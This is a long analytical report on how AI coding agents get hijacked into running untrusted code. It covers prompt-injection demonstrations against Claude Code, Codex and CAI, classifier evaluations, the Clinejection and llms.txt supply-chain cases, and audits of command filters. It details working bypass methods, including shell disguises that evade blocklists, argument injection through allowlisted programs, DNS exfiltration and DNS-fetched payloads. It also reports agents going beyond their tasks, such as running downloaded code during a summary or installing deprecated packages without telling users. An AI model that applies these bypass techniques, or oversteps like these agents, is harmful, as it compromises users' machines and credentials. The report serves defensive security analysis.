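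Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised that the added files weren't part of the real library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes recognised that the program didn't match the source code supplied with it, but both ran the program anyway. AI Now's account of the attack doesn't make clear whether Codex ran the program inside the sandbox without review or the reviewer allowed it to run outside. The researchers did not try to escape from a sandbox.

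Rehberger, a security researcher, published his test in late August. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how a page posing as an archive of notebook records led Claude to download a set of files. Claude wrote a Python program to decode them, and Python loaded one of the downloaded files in place of a standard module. Rehberger tried three variants five times each. In one of them, the attacker's code started a second Claude Code session with its own tools.

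In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet ran `/init`, a command that has Claude Code study a project and write notes for later sessions. The project contained only a picture, and clues hidden in it led the agent to an online puzzle that it could finish only by running a program from the attacker's server. The agent ran the program in six of ten trials, and the classifier blocked it in the other four. Even so, veganmosfet calls Opus 5 with auto mode the hardest target for prompt injection they have seen.

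### Whether a security test is a research-only request

The full request in Friendly Fire was "Perform security testing on", followed by the library's location. AI Now describes the task as merely reviewing source code, but security testing often includes running analysis tools or the software itself. The request therefore doesn't fit a research-only agent, which has no authority to run programs. A request to read the code and list its weaknesses would have been a better test.

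However, the user had not agreed to run whatever programs the library contained. People ask for a security test because they don't yet trust the code. The agent had permission to run something but chose badly, much like the OpenClaw agent that deleted files during a requested clean-up.

The other two requests are better evidence about research agents. A summary requires only reading, and `/init` requires reading and writing some notes. In both cases, Claude went beyond the request and tried to decode what it had found, which required running a program. It could have reported that the page was unreadable, or that the project contained only a picture.

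Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) had already hijacked security agents this way in *Cybersecurity AI*. Their targets were built with CAI, an open-source framework for finding and exploiting security flaws. When an agent examined a hostile server, the server returned a page containing a disguised command. The agent took the command for evidence of a flaw and prepared to run it. The researchers tried 14 variants ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts worked. These agents were told to exploit what they found, so they were even further from a research-only role than the agents in Friendly Fire.

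After the researchers added several layers of protection, none of the 140 attempts worked. Some of those layers detected patterns taken from the attacks themselves. The protection is useful against known attacks, but this result doesn't show how well it would work against an attack written to avoid those patterns.

### Why the classifiers let the commands through

In Friendly Fire, the user's request made the command look legitimate. Claude Code's classifier would have received a request for security testing, followed by a command to run what appeared to be a security script. Anthropic had already found that its classifier too readily treated users' statements as consent, which may have happened here.

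In Rehberger's attack, Claude tried to read the page, downloaded an archive when that failed, unpacked it, refused to run the decoding program inside and wrote its own. Each step was defensible, and refusing the supplied program was cautious. But Rehberger had planned for the refusal. The attack depended on a malicious file in the archive, which a decoder that Claude wrote would load. The classifier probably never received that file, because Claude Code strips tool results, including the archive's contents, from the requests it sends to the classifier.

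Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's objection that this isn't classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed a malicious instruction from the website. He calls it a "confused environment attack". The distinction matters for defence because a filter that searches pages for hostile instructions may miss an attack that works through error messages and file names.

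Willison also quotes Rehberger's observation that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. The classifier had earlier allowed the step that started the program.

In veganmosfet's test, the classifier had better information but still made inconsistent decisions. It scores each action's severity, and Claude Code blocks anything above 50. In one run, the agent's command openly ran the downloaded program inside a makeshift restraint the agent had written in Python. The classifier scored this 78, with the correct explanation that the restraint was no substitute for a real sandbox. In another run, the agent put the download and execution into a longer script of its own. The command that started this script looked like it was submitting a quiz answer, and the classifier scored it 15.

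The agent had written that script itself, so the classifier had its text in the history. By Anthropic's principle, the classifier should have judged what the script would do. A longer chain of ordinary-looking steps apparently made that harder.

### An evaluation with no successful attacks

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test current products against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing. In Claude Code 2.1.205 with auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In Codex 0.144.5 with auto-review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

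Two of the Claude models also appear in the successful demonstrations. AI Now compromised Sonnet 5, and both Rehberger and veganmosfet compromised Opus 5. Differences between models therefore can't explain the contrast.

The evaluation provides little evidence about how well the classifier works, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. Anthropic reports that without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the attacks succeeded against its latest models in an average of 0.09% of attempts. That rate is consistent with 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, the total if three models faced 720 attempts each. Adding auto mode would then have reduced the successes from two to zero, a change that could easily be due to chance.

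Codex improved more with its safeguards on. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and no sandbox, compared with 5.83% under auto-review. Auto-review runs together with a sandbox, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reviewer contributed. OpenAI had released a new version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and the evaluation was done for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

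In a smaller exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of those attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again with others that Anthropic had never received. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were built to find failures, so 7% is not the rate to expect in everyday use. It is still a better guide than the 720 attempts to what happens once the model has been fooled.

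Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for more independent confirmation of the zero result. He described an attack he thought auto mode could not stop, in which a project's test instructions include fetching a malicious package. Friendly Fire, published a month earlier, used a similar approach with a security check instead of tests.

### How much the counts establish

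The successful demonstrations used small samples. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with a count. For three successes in five runs, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen that rarely.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
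|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, lowest rate for a variant, 3 of 5 | 60% | 14.7% to 94.7% |
| Rehberger, highest rate for a variant, 4 of 5 | 80% | 28.4% to 99.5% |
| veganmosfet, 6 of 10 | 60% | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| Trajectory Labs, 0 of 720 attempts | 0% | 0% to 0.51% |
| Trajectory Labs, 0 of 72 scenarios | 0% | 0% to 5.0% |

Five runs are too few to tell whether one of Rehberger's variants works better than another, but the attacks weren't flukes. Even at the lower end of the widest interval, about one attempt in seven would run the attacker's code, which is far too often for an agent with access to someone's files.

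For the Trajectory Labs result, suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of 720 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^720. Setting this equal to 0.025, to match the other intervals, gives an upper limit of about 0.51%. (A one-sided 95% bound, which uses 0.05 instead, gives 0.42%.)

The attempts probably weren't independent, though. Ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack, and an attack that has failed nine times will probably fail the tenth. It is more cautious to count each scenario once. No scenario succeeded in any of its ten runs, so the same calculation with 72 scenarios instead of 720 attempts gives an upper limit of 5.0% (4.1% one-sided) on the share of similar scenarios that would succeed at least once in ten runs. Testing three models on the same 72 scenarios adds attempts but no new attacks, so it does little to lower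 this limit.

Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. They are calculated as if the 72 scenarios were a random sample from some larger collection, but nobody can sample the attacks people will invent next year. Attackers also keep trying until they find an attack that works and then use that one, rather than choosing at random.

If one attack in a collection of 1,000 worked two times out of three and the rest never worked, a random sample of 72 would miss the working attack about 93% of the time. The average success rate across the collection would be under 0.1%, well below either limit, but an attacker who had found the working attack would still succeed in two attempts out of three.

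The results probably differ because Rehberger tailored his attack to the model he tested and Trajectory Labs did not. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the reported results, so every model in the comparison faced attacks designed for a different one. Rehberger aimed his attack at Opus 5 in auto mode and disguised the malicious file to get it past Claude's checks. He described his results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Readers can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary web page will compromise an ordinary user, or use the Trajectory Labs evaluation to estimate how often a determined attacker will fail.

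What counted as success also differed. The demonstrations counted any run in which the attacker's program started, while Trajectory Labs counted irreversible harm.

### The vendors' replies and later versions

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. According to his paraphrase in The Next Web, the company called it a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, with no guarantee of security. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and doesn't expect a classifier to catch determined attacks built from individually harmless steps. Crosley attributes to Anthropic the view that the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with control of network access, but The Next Web attributes that view to Rehberger.

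The reply is consistent with Anthropic's August announcement, in which the company said that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But a user who never changed the default could easily have taken the result of zero in 720 as a stronger assurance.

The AI Now Institute goes further than Rehberger. It advises against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code take in untrusted data, and against using such agents for cyber defence or critical infrastructure at all. It doubts that human approval would help, because people stop paying attention, and it considers sandboxes too unreliable.

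Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disputed the wider conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He argued that the weakness comes from giving one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. Friendly Fire supports this narrower claim better than the wider conclusion, because AI Now tested only agents that could both read and run code.

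Anthropic has changed auto mode considerably since September. By late November, it was the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, beginning with version 2.1.283. Anthropic had also begun moving the review to its own servers in many sessions, and Claude Code now refuses an action if the server returns no verdict. Version 2.1.257 added default blocks on tunnels to public hosts and on reading the host machine's credentials. When a sandboxed command needs the network, the classifier now reviews the list of addresses along with the command, and the sandbox opens only the approved addresses.

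The test by veganmosfet used version 2.1.228, so its 60% figure may not hold for current versions. Both August attacks fetched further code from the attacker's server, so the limit on network addresses could have interfered with them, but it applies only to commands that run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

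## Observation of agents running untrusted commands inside companies

In all the tests described so far, the testers chose the task, the machine and the hostile text. A different kind of evidence comes from agents that other people use for their own work. In August 2026, an Israeli startup reported that coding agents inside large companies had run software packages it had published as a test. Six months earlier, someone had published an unauthorized version of the coding tool Cline, apparently after manipulating an agent that sorted the project's bug reports.

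### Guidance files that name packages nobody owns

An llms.txt file is a plain-text guide to a website, written for AI agents. Software companies use these files to give setup instructions, often including commands that install their product. Many sites also publish a second file, llms-full.txt.

An install command usually names a package, a bundle of code that the installer downloads from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Anyone can register an unused name there, so if a company's instructions include an unregistered package name, the first person to register it decides what the command installs. Similarly, if a command downloads a script from an expired web domain, whoever registers the domain next decides what the script contains.

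The startup looked for such names. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies it as Pandex. According to an account of the scan quoted in Schneier's (2026) *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, the researchers checked 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies, and found 8,265 files of the two kinds. Of these, 120 (about 1.5%), each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* gives the number of risky commands as 227, or about two per affected file.

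Tom's Hardware reports slightly different totals (8,565 files and 237 references), which would barely change the proportions. The missing packages belonged to six registries, and the unclaimed domains included abandoned addresses on hosting services. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes, including copying errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation in which a language model made up a name.

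The 120 sites belong to the companies that published the instructions. A scan of websites can't identify the companies at risk, which are the ones whose agents follow those instructions.

### Harmless packages as sensors

To find out whether agents acted on the instructions, the researchers registered a few of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages under them. Any machine that ran one of the packages contacted the researchers' server.

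A signal from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour. Tom's Hardware reports a first response after four minutes, and both figures could be right if the earlier signal came from elsewhere. Over time the researchers received a few dozen more signals, from startups and other Fortune 500 companies.

A signal alone shows only that some machine ran the package. Security companies automatically download and run new packages to look for malware, so a very early signal might come from a scanner. The test packages also recorded their parent processes, meaning the program that started the installation, the program that started that one, and so on. This chain leads back to a terminal window when a developer types the install command, but includes the agent's own program when an agent issues it. The researchers found Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, in the recorded chains.

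This is good evidence that agents on company networks install code that nobody there has vetted. It is weaker evidence that they find the code through llms.txt files, because the parent processes don't show whether an agent read the package's name in the file, in the vendor's ordinary documentation or in the user's request. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, cites a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, in which 97% of the llms.txt files received no requests. Files with installation instructions may be among the few that agents read, but the sensor data doesn't show whether they are.

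### Honest instructions and a stranger's code

In remarks that a reader reproduced below Schneier's post, Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says these cases differ from prompt injection because nobody had to plant anything in the files. A real company writes a harmless instruction in its own documentation, and the instruction becomes dangerous later, when someone else claims the package or domain it names.

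The agent wrongly assumes that a package is safe because a vendor the user trusts wrote the command to install it. The vendor did write the command, but the registry delivers code from whoever owns the package name. A filter that searches pages for hostile text would find nothing wrong, and security software on the computer may not help either. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the activity looks to such software like a trusted agent using a standard installer to fetch a package from a trusted registry.

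Planted instructions seem to be rare in llms.txt files. According to Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*, Common Crawl analysed more than 500,000 of the files, and ten matched its strictest test for instructions aimed at a model. Four of the ten were genuine, and someone had inserted each of them to make a point. A strict test would miss a well-disguised attack, and the two studies sampled different sites.

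### The clerk.com case

Clerk sells software that handles logins and user accounts. Its file for agents contained a command to run a program called clerk-next-fix-auth-protection through npx, a tool that comes with npm. In this case, someone had already claimed the name and published real malware under it.

npx first searches the project's installed packages for the program. If none of them supplies it, npx searches npm for a package with the program's name, downloads it and runs it.

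In its July 2026 documentation, Clerk tells developers to install @clerk/eslint-plugin. Clerk's *Migrate away from Middleware-based auth checks* adds that this package includes a tool for making fixes in bulk, which the command was apparently meant to start. The command was correct for a developer who had installed the plugin, but an agent that skipped this step would get whatever was on npm under the program's name. An unknown party, not Clerk, had registered that name.

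Clerk corrected the file after the researchers reported the problem. According to Xakep, the company said that agents that had the program from its plugin were safe, but that others could have installed malware. Mondo reports that it is not known whether anyone was infected this way, so the case confirms only that malware was available to any agent that ran the command without the plugin. It's also unclear whether the attacker was targeting agents or people, who skip installation steps too.

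### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent developed on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an issue. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that Cline's maintainers added an AI agent on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming issues. The agent ran with broad privileges in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects.

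The agent used Claude. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the agent had tools to run shell commands and to write and edit files, and that any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. Instructions in the issue's title could reach the agent's prompt.

The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* page describes the attack as reported, and in outline it works like this:

1. An outsider opens an issue with instructions in it, and the sorting agent runs a command for them.
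2. The command leaves altered files in a cache, a store of files that the project's automated jobs share to save time.
3. A job with permission to publish new versions of Cline loads the altered files, which gives the attacker its credentials.
4. The attacker uses them to publish a version of Cline on npm.
5. Anyone who installs that version also runs a script the attacker added to it.

On 17 February 2026, an unauthorized party published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release was available for about eight hours, and a script in it installed the agent program OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline called OpenClaw non-malicious, but users had not asked for it, and the same script could have installed something harmful.

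Outside code therefore ran in two places. The sorting agent was manipulated through an issue into running commands on the machine that handled the project's automated jobs. The users' computers ran the added script because npm runs such scripts during installation, so no agent had to be deceived at that stage.

The evidence is stronger for the end of this sequence than for its beginning. GitHub's security advisory, which SafeDep cites, confirms that someone gained access to a publishing token and released the altered version. The link to the sorting agent depends on investigators' reconstructions. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that someone else noticed his proof of concept before he announced it and used it on the real project.

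Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to 17 February, eight days after Khan's public disclosure on 9 February. By Khan's dates, the sorting agent was no longer vulnerable after the day of the disclosure. If the attacker went through the agent, they must have manipulated it by then and used the stolen access later. The publishing token still worked on 17 February, so removing the agent was not enough to keep the attacker out.

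Sorting issues requires reading them and perhaps adding a label or a reply. An agent limited to those actions could still have mislabelled an issue or posted a foolish reply, but it could not have run the attacker's command. The shared cache then let the damage spread to a job with more authority than the agent. Cline got no more protection from splitting work between jobs than the laboratory systems got from splitting it between agents.

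### Installations from a planted file and from memory

In October 2026, the security company Forever Security stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install a malicious npm package. The company's researchers traced the attempt to a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Such files are the counterpart of Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, and this one looked like engineering guidelines. A website can save a file to Downloads without the user's permission, but nobody knows how this file got there.

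The package was not installed, so the incident shows only that the attack was in circulation and that an agent had begun to follow it. When Forever's researchers reproduced the attack, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, and the attack did not depend on what the user asked for. A request for a summary would presumably have been enough.

According to Forever's figures, reported in Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, half of its customers run an agent in that folder at least sometimes, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. These figures count opportunities for an attack, and Forever sells protection against such attacks.

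Agents can also install risky software without reading any instructions to do so. MCP servers connect agents to outside services, and Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an outdated one. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that in 98% of these sessions the agent apparently supplied the server's name from its training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old server by name. Glow Labs looked only at sessions with an outdated server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake.

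In one session, an agent looked up a package in the registry, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

One of the outdated servers is especially relevant to research agents because it lets them control a web browser. A flaw in the server allows a prompt injection to start any program on the machine in place of the browser. The command needs no approval beyond the developer's approval of web browsing. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and do not plan a fix. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use the flaw.

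### Missing counts, tasks and roles

None of these cases shows how likely an agent is to run an untrusted command, because the number of agents that read the same instruction and ignored it is unknown. The sensors recorded only the agents that ran the package, so a few dozen signals could come from a hundred agents that read the documentation or from a hundred thousand.

The agents' tasks are also mostly unknown.

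| Case | Task | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Pandex's test packages | Unknown | Harmless code, a few dozen times |
| clerk.com | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cline | Sorting bug reports | Reportedly the attacker's commands, then OpenClaw on users' computers |
| Forever's customer | Unknown | Not the malicious package, because monitoring software stopped its installation |
| Glow Labs' transcripts | In the documented example, setting up a connection to GitHub | Outdated servers, with no known attack |

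As in Friendly Fire, the task matters. A developer authorizes an install command by asking an agent to set up a vendor's software, but not by asking it to summarize the vendor's documentation. Pandex's server would have received the same signal in both cases. Telling the two cases apart would require the user's request, the agent's list of tools and a record of any approvals.

No agent in these cases is known to have had a research-only role. The agent at Cline came closest, since its job was mainly to read, but its maintainers had given it shell access.

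## Code audits of command filters and read-only modes

Cline's maintainers gave their agent a general-purpose shell. Developers who want to limit an agent's shell use usually check each command against a blocklist or an allowlist before it runs. A blocklist names dangerous text, and the software refuses any command that contains it. An allowlist names commands the developer considers harmless, often because they only read data, and the software refuses any other command or asks the user to approve it.

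Audits published in 2025 and 2026 found that both allowlists and denylists of commands often let an attacker run programs, so an allowlist of reading commands may suit a research agent less well than it appears to.

### What a blocklist misses

A blocklist compares the text of a command with a set of patterns. The shell then transforms that text before it runs anything, in roughly this order:

1. It splits the line at the symbols that join commands.
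2. It replaces variables with their values, and replaces any nested command with that command's output.
3. It splits the results into words and turns wildcards into the names of matching files.
4. It removes quotation marks.
5. It starts the program named by the first word and passes it the other words as arguments.

The filter examines the text the model wrote, but the damage depends on the command left after the fourth step. Many different texts produce the same command, so an attacker only has to find a text that matches none of the filter's patterns. The filter can't reliably work out the final command from the text, because the result also depends on the variables and files on the machine at that moment.

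MS-Agent, an open-source framework for building agents, had a blocklist of this kind on its shell tool. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) reports that attackers could bypass it, and that an agent could be exposed just by summarising a document. INCIBE (2026), Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to 1.6.0rc1 as affected and rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10. Itamar Yochpaz, who found the flaw, considers pattern blocklists a known unsafe design, according to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in MS-Agent AI Framework Can Allow Full System Compromise*.

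The CERT Coordination Center notified the developers in January 2026 and had received neither a patch nor a statement when it published its note on 2 March. It advised users to replace the blocklist with a strict allowlist, isolate the agent, and run it only on content they trust or have checked, which isn't possible for an agent that reads the open web.

### Permitted programs with dangerous options

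The main weakness of allowlists is argument injection, because the options of a permitted program may let it write files or start other programs.

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published in October 2025, describes how the company audits agents for ways around command approval. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running code on someone else's machine.) The auditors first identify which commands an agent may run without approval and how its software runs them. They then look for options in those commands that write or execute files, using public catalogues of ordinary programs that attackers misuse. They counted an attack only if a single prompt was enough to run code without the approval the product normally required.

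The auditors succeeded against three popular agents, which they didn't name because they were still working through disclosure with the vendors:

- One agent could run a project's tests without approval. The testing program has an option for running the tests through another program, and the auditors used it to start a shell, which was not on the allowlist.
- Another agent had a shorter list. It filtered the best-known dangerous options and asked the user before creating files. The auditors found a version-control command that could write its output to a file and a search program that could execute the file.
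- The last agent had a separate handler for each tool, so the model supplied only a search term and the handler built the command. The handler put the term where the program also accepted options. A search term that looked like an option therefore became one, and the program ran a file that the agent had created a moment earlier.

Most of the systems Trail of Bits examines already run permitted commands without a shell, which doesn't prevent argument injection.

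These results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. The auditors typed the prompts themselves. They report that the same prompts also work when planted in code comments, repositories or logs, but they give no success rates. Their view that the flaw is common in agents that run commands is based on their experience, not a survey.

Even a command that changes nothing can do harm. *Claude Code*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a flaw that let a hijacked agent send out secrets such as API keys through DNS requests, without the user's approval. DNS translates domain names into network addresses. A request for a name reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns the domain can read a secret placed in the name. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025.

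### GuardFall's survey of eleven agents

The broadest of these audits is *GuardFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI in June 2026. Adversa first found a way past the 30-pattern blocklist in Hermes, then examined ten other popular open-source agents. For each one, it copied the code at a recorded version and wrote a program that fed disguised commands directly to the filter. It then ran the agents themselves with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on planted content, such as project instructions and tool results, and checked whether a marker file had changed.

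Four of the disguises exploit the difference between *s* and *e*(*s*): quotation marks that the shell removes, variables that turn into spaces, program names that a nested command produces, and encoded text that a later command decodes and passes to a shell. Adversa also tried ordinary programs with destructive options, much as Trail of Bits had.

| Protection | Agents | Test commands that got through |
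|---|---|---|
| Patterns compared with the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | opencode 16 of 16; Goose 22 of 23; Hermes failed on all five kinds |
| Patterns compared after splitting the command into words | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | Cline 2 of 13; Roo-Code 4 of 18 |
| User approval, no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No filter to test |
| Container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Commands run, but inside the container |
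| Five-step check | Continue | 0 of 21 |

Cline's figure is for an allowlist and a blocklist together. With the blocklist alone, 8 of the 13 commands got through.

Adversa AI concludes that ten of the eleven agents were exploitable, but it defeated a command filter in only five of them. Three had no filter and relied on the user's approval, which is no longer required once someone turns on automatic execution. The two container agents were exploitable only in a documented local mode that runs commands directly on the user's machine. Continue, the eleventh agent, also has a documented automatic mode in which most of the attack commands got through, so it would count as exploitable by the standard Adversa applied to the container agents.

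The attacks also required the model to issue the command. Sonnet 4.6 refused a direct request to delete files but issued the same command when it appeared to be a routine build step. In one test on Cline, the model recognised planted instructions and ran a harmless search instead. After the testers reworded the instructions to sound authoritative, the model issued a deletion command, and the filter allowed the command because the user had approved the program involved.

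Aider reads a settings file from the project folder, so a malicious project can switch on automatic testing and supply the test command. Aider then runs the attacker's command after the first edit the user accepts.

Adversa sells security services for AI systems, and it did not test closed-source agents. Its findings on the filters are easier to check than those of Trail of Bits because it named the agents and published its tests.

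### How Continue checks a command

Continue, a coding assistant, puts each command through five steps:

1. It splits the command into words as the shell would, so stray quotation marks no longer hide a program's name.
2. If a word contains a variable, it asks the user, whichever program the command names.
3. It extracts nested commands and checks them by the same rules. The whole command can't get a more lenient verdict than the commands nested in it.
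4. If the command passes its output to a shell or another interpreter, Continue asks the user.
5. It refuses a fixed list of destructive commands, even if the user has allowed them.

Continue differs from the other filters mainly in that it asks the user when it can't determine what a command will do. In live tests of its default mode, it blocked or asked about all 24 attack commands.

Adversa still found two gaps in Continue's check. It can miss a command nested inside a quoted argument, and its fixed list covers only the most common destructive options. The result of 0 in 21 therefore applies only to the commands tested.

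Continue also asks about many harmless commands, because ordinary commands often use variables, for example to refer to the user's home folder. This encourages people to turn on automatic mode, where the command-line version runs those commands without asking. In that mode, 18 of the 24 attack commands ran or would have run. Continue blocked the other six because they were on its list of forbidden commands.

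### How much a careful filter catches

Another approach is to estimate how dangerous a command is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a filter that first undoes common disguises without running anything, then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. These cover what the program does, which files it touches, whether it matches any of 139 known attack patterns, and how the command is structured. CARE combines them as follows:

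score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and refuses one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it refuses the command if one kind of evidence is strong enough by itself, and otherwise a language model decides. In one example, a command set a script to run when the shell closed. The command scored 0.60 for meaning and 0 for everything else, which gave it an overall score of 0.18. The model then judged it dangerous, and CARE refused it.

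The main test had 220 dangerous commands, mostly from public collections of attacks, and 329 safe ones. Liu and colleagues also tested CARE on three outside collections. The counts given below for those collections are calculated from the scores they report.

| Test set | Dangerous commands detected | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 167 of 220 (75.9%) | 3 of 329 (0.9%) |
| Ordinary programs misused | 41 of 69 (59%) | 9 of 69 (13%) |
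| Disguised commands | 222 of 250 (89%) | 29 of 250 (12%) |
| Published exploits | 66 of 123 (54%) | 10 of 123 (8%) |

CARE did much better on disguised commands than on misused programs. A limited set of rules is enough to undo a disguise, but recognising misuse requires knowing what each of a program's options does.

Adding the language model reduced false alarms in the main test from six to three, with no change in detections, but it let more commands succeed in another test. That test used 600 commands that a model had written in response to harmful requests. When run in a container without a filter, 449 succeeded. CARE's fixed rules alone cut this to 224, but the full system let 315 succeed because the judging model approved some commands that the rules had flagged. The same model had written the commands, which may have made it a poor judge of them.

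Liu and colleagues also use their main results to estimate how CARE would perform in use. If 100 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 harmless commands. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes. The misses matter more, because an attacker who finds a command that gets through can reuse it, and none of the test commands came from an attacker who had adapted to CARE.

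The CARE paper describes CARE as a complement to sandboxing, not a replacement. CARE checks one command at a time, so it isn't designed to catch an attack that downloads a file in one step and runs it in another.

### When the effect is not in the command

Even a filter that parses a command's text perfectly can miss a harmful command, because the harmful instructions may be in another file. In one of Adversa's tests, Plandex ran `make test`, an ordinary command for testing a project, but the project's build file made the command delete the user's cloud credentials first.

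A check that also read the build file could have caught this. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe an attack in which the harmful text isn't in the project at all. They built it for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. The user asks Claude Code to get a project running, and the attack proceeds like this:

1. The agent reads ordinary setup instructions and installs the project's requirements.
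2. The program stops with an error saying that it needs initialising, and names the command to use.
3. The agent runs the command, which starts a script in the project.
4. The script requests a text record from the attacker's domain through DNS and runs the contents as a command.
5. That command gives the attacker a shell with the user's rights.

The attacker can change the final command at any time by editing the DNS record. Anyone who reviewed the project beforehand would not have found the command in it.

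Hall and Engelbrecht overstate how well hidden the attack is when they write that every file passes review. The script plainly runs whatever text it receives from the network, and a careful reviewer should reject that without knowing what the text will be. Hall and Engelbrecht also don't report how many attempts they made or which permission mode they used. The user's request required running the project's code, so the agent's role wasn't limited to research.

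They recommend that agents show what a command will execute, including anything its scripts fetch, as Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also reports. This would help, but the attacker's server can return something harmless during the check and something else when the command runs. To prevent that, the software would have to save the content it checked and run that copy. A research agent can avoid the problem by never running a project's code.

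### Read-only and planning modes in Claude Code

Claude Code has a built-in allowlist of read-only commands that it runs without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, this list applies in every permission mode, with some exceptions, and includes programs that list, display and search files.

The exceptions address many of the weaknesses the auditors found. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before running a file search that would delete something or start a program, and before running any command it can't fully parse. It also asks about some wildcards, because a wildcard could expand to a file name that the program would read as an option. Attackers have previously bypassed its read-only check through a flaw in versions before 1.0.93, which Liu and colleagues cite.

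Users can add their own rules, but Anthropic warns that a rule against a particular command isn't a security boundary around the program, because the agent could start the program another way. A rule that denies the whole Bash tool is stronger because it removes the tool from the model's context, and Claude Code, not the model, enforces the rule.

The table shows how the modes differ in what they restrict. It is based on the November documentation and, for `dontAsk`, on a September copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

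| Setting | File edits | Shell commands | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan mode | Usually blocked until the user approves a plan | Depends on the session | An instruction to the model, plus Claude Code's checks in most sessions |
| `dontAsk` mode | Only if approved in advance | The read-only set and commands approved in advance | Claude Code's allowlist |
| A rule denying Bash, in any mode | Depends on the mode | None through the Bash tool | The tool list |

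None of these settings relies on the operating system, as Claude Code's separate sandbox does.

Plan mode lets the model run shell commands to explore, even though it sounds the most like a research-only role and the model's instructions are to research and propose changes without making them. By default, the approval classifier reviews those commands when auto mode is available. Otherwise, Claude Code prompts the user to approve any command outside the read-only set.

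According to Anthropic, plan mode doesn't block edits in an interactive terminal session where the user has made the option to bypass permissions available, and most commands run without a classifier check or a prompt. Apart from any deny rules and a few remaining prompts, only the instruction to the model keeps such a session read-only.

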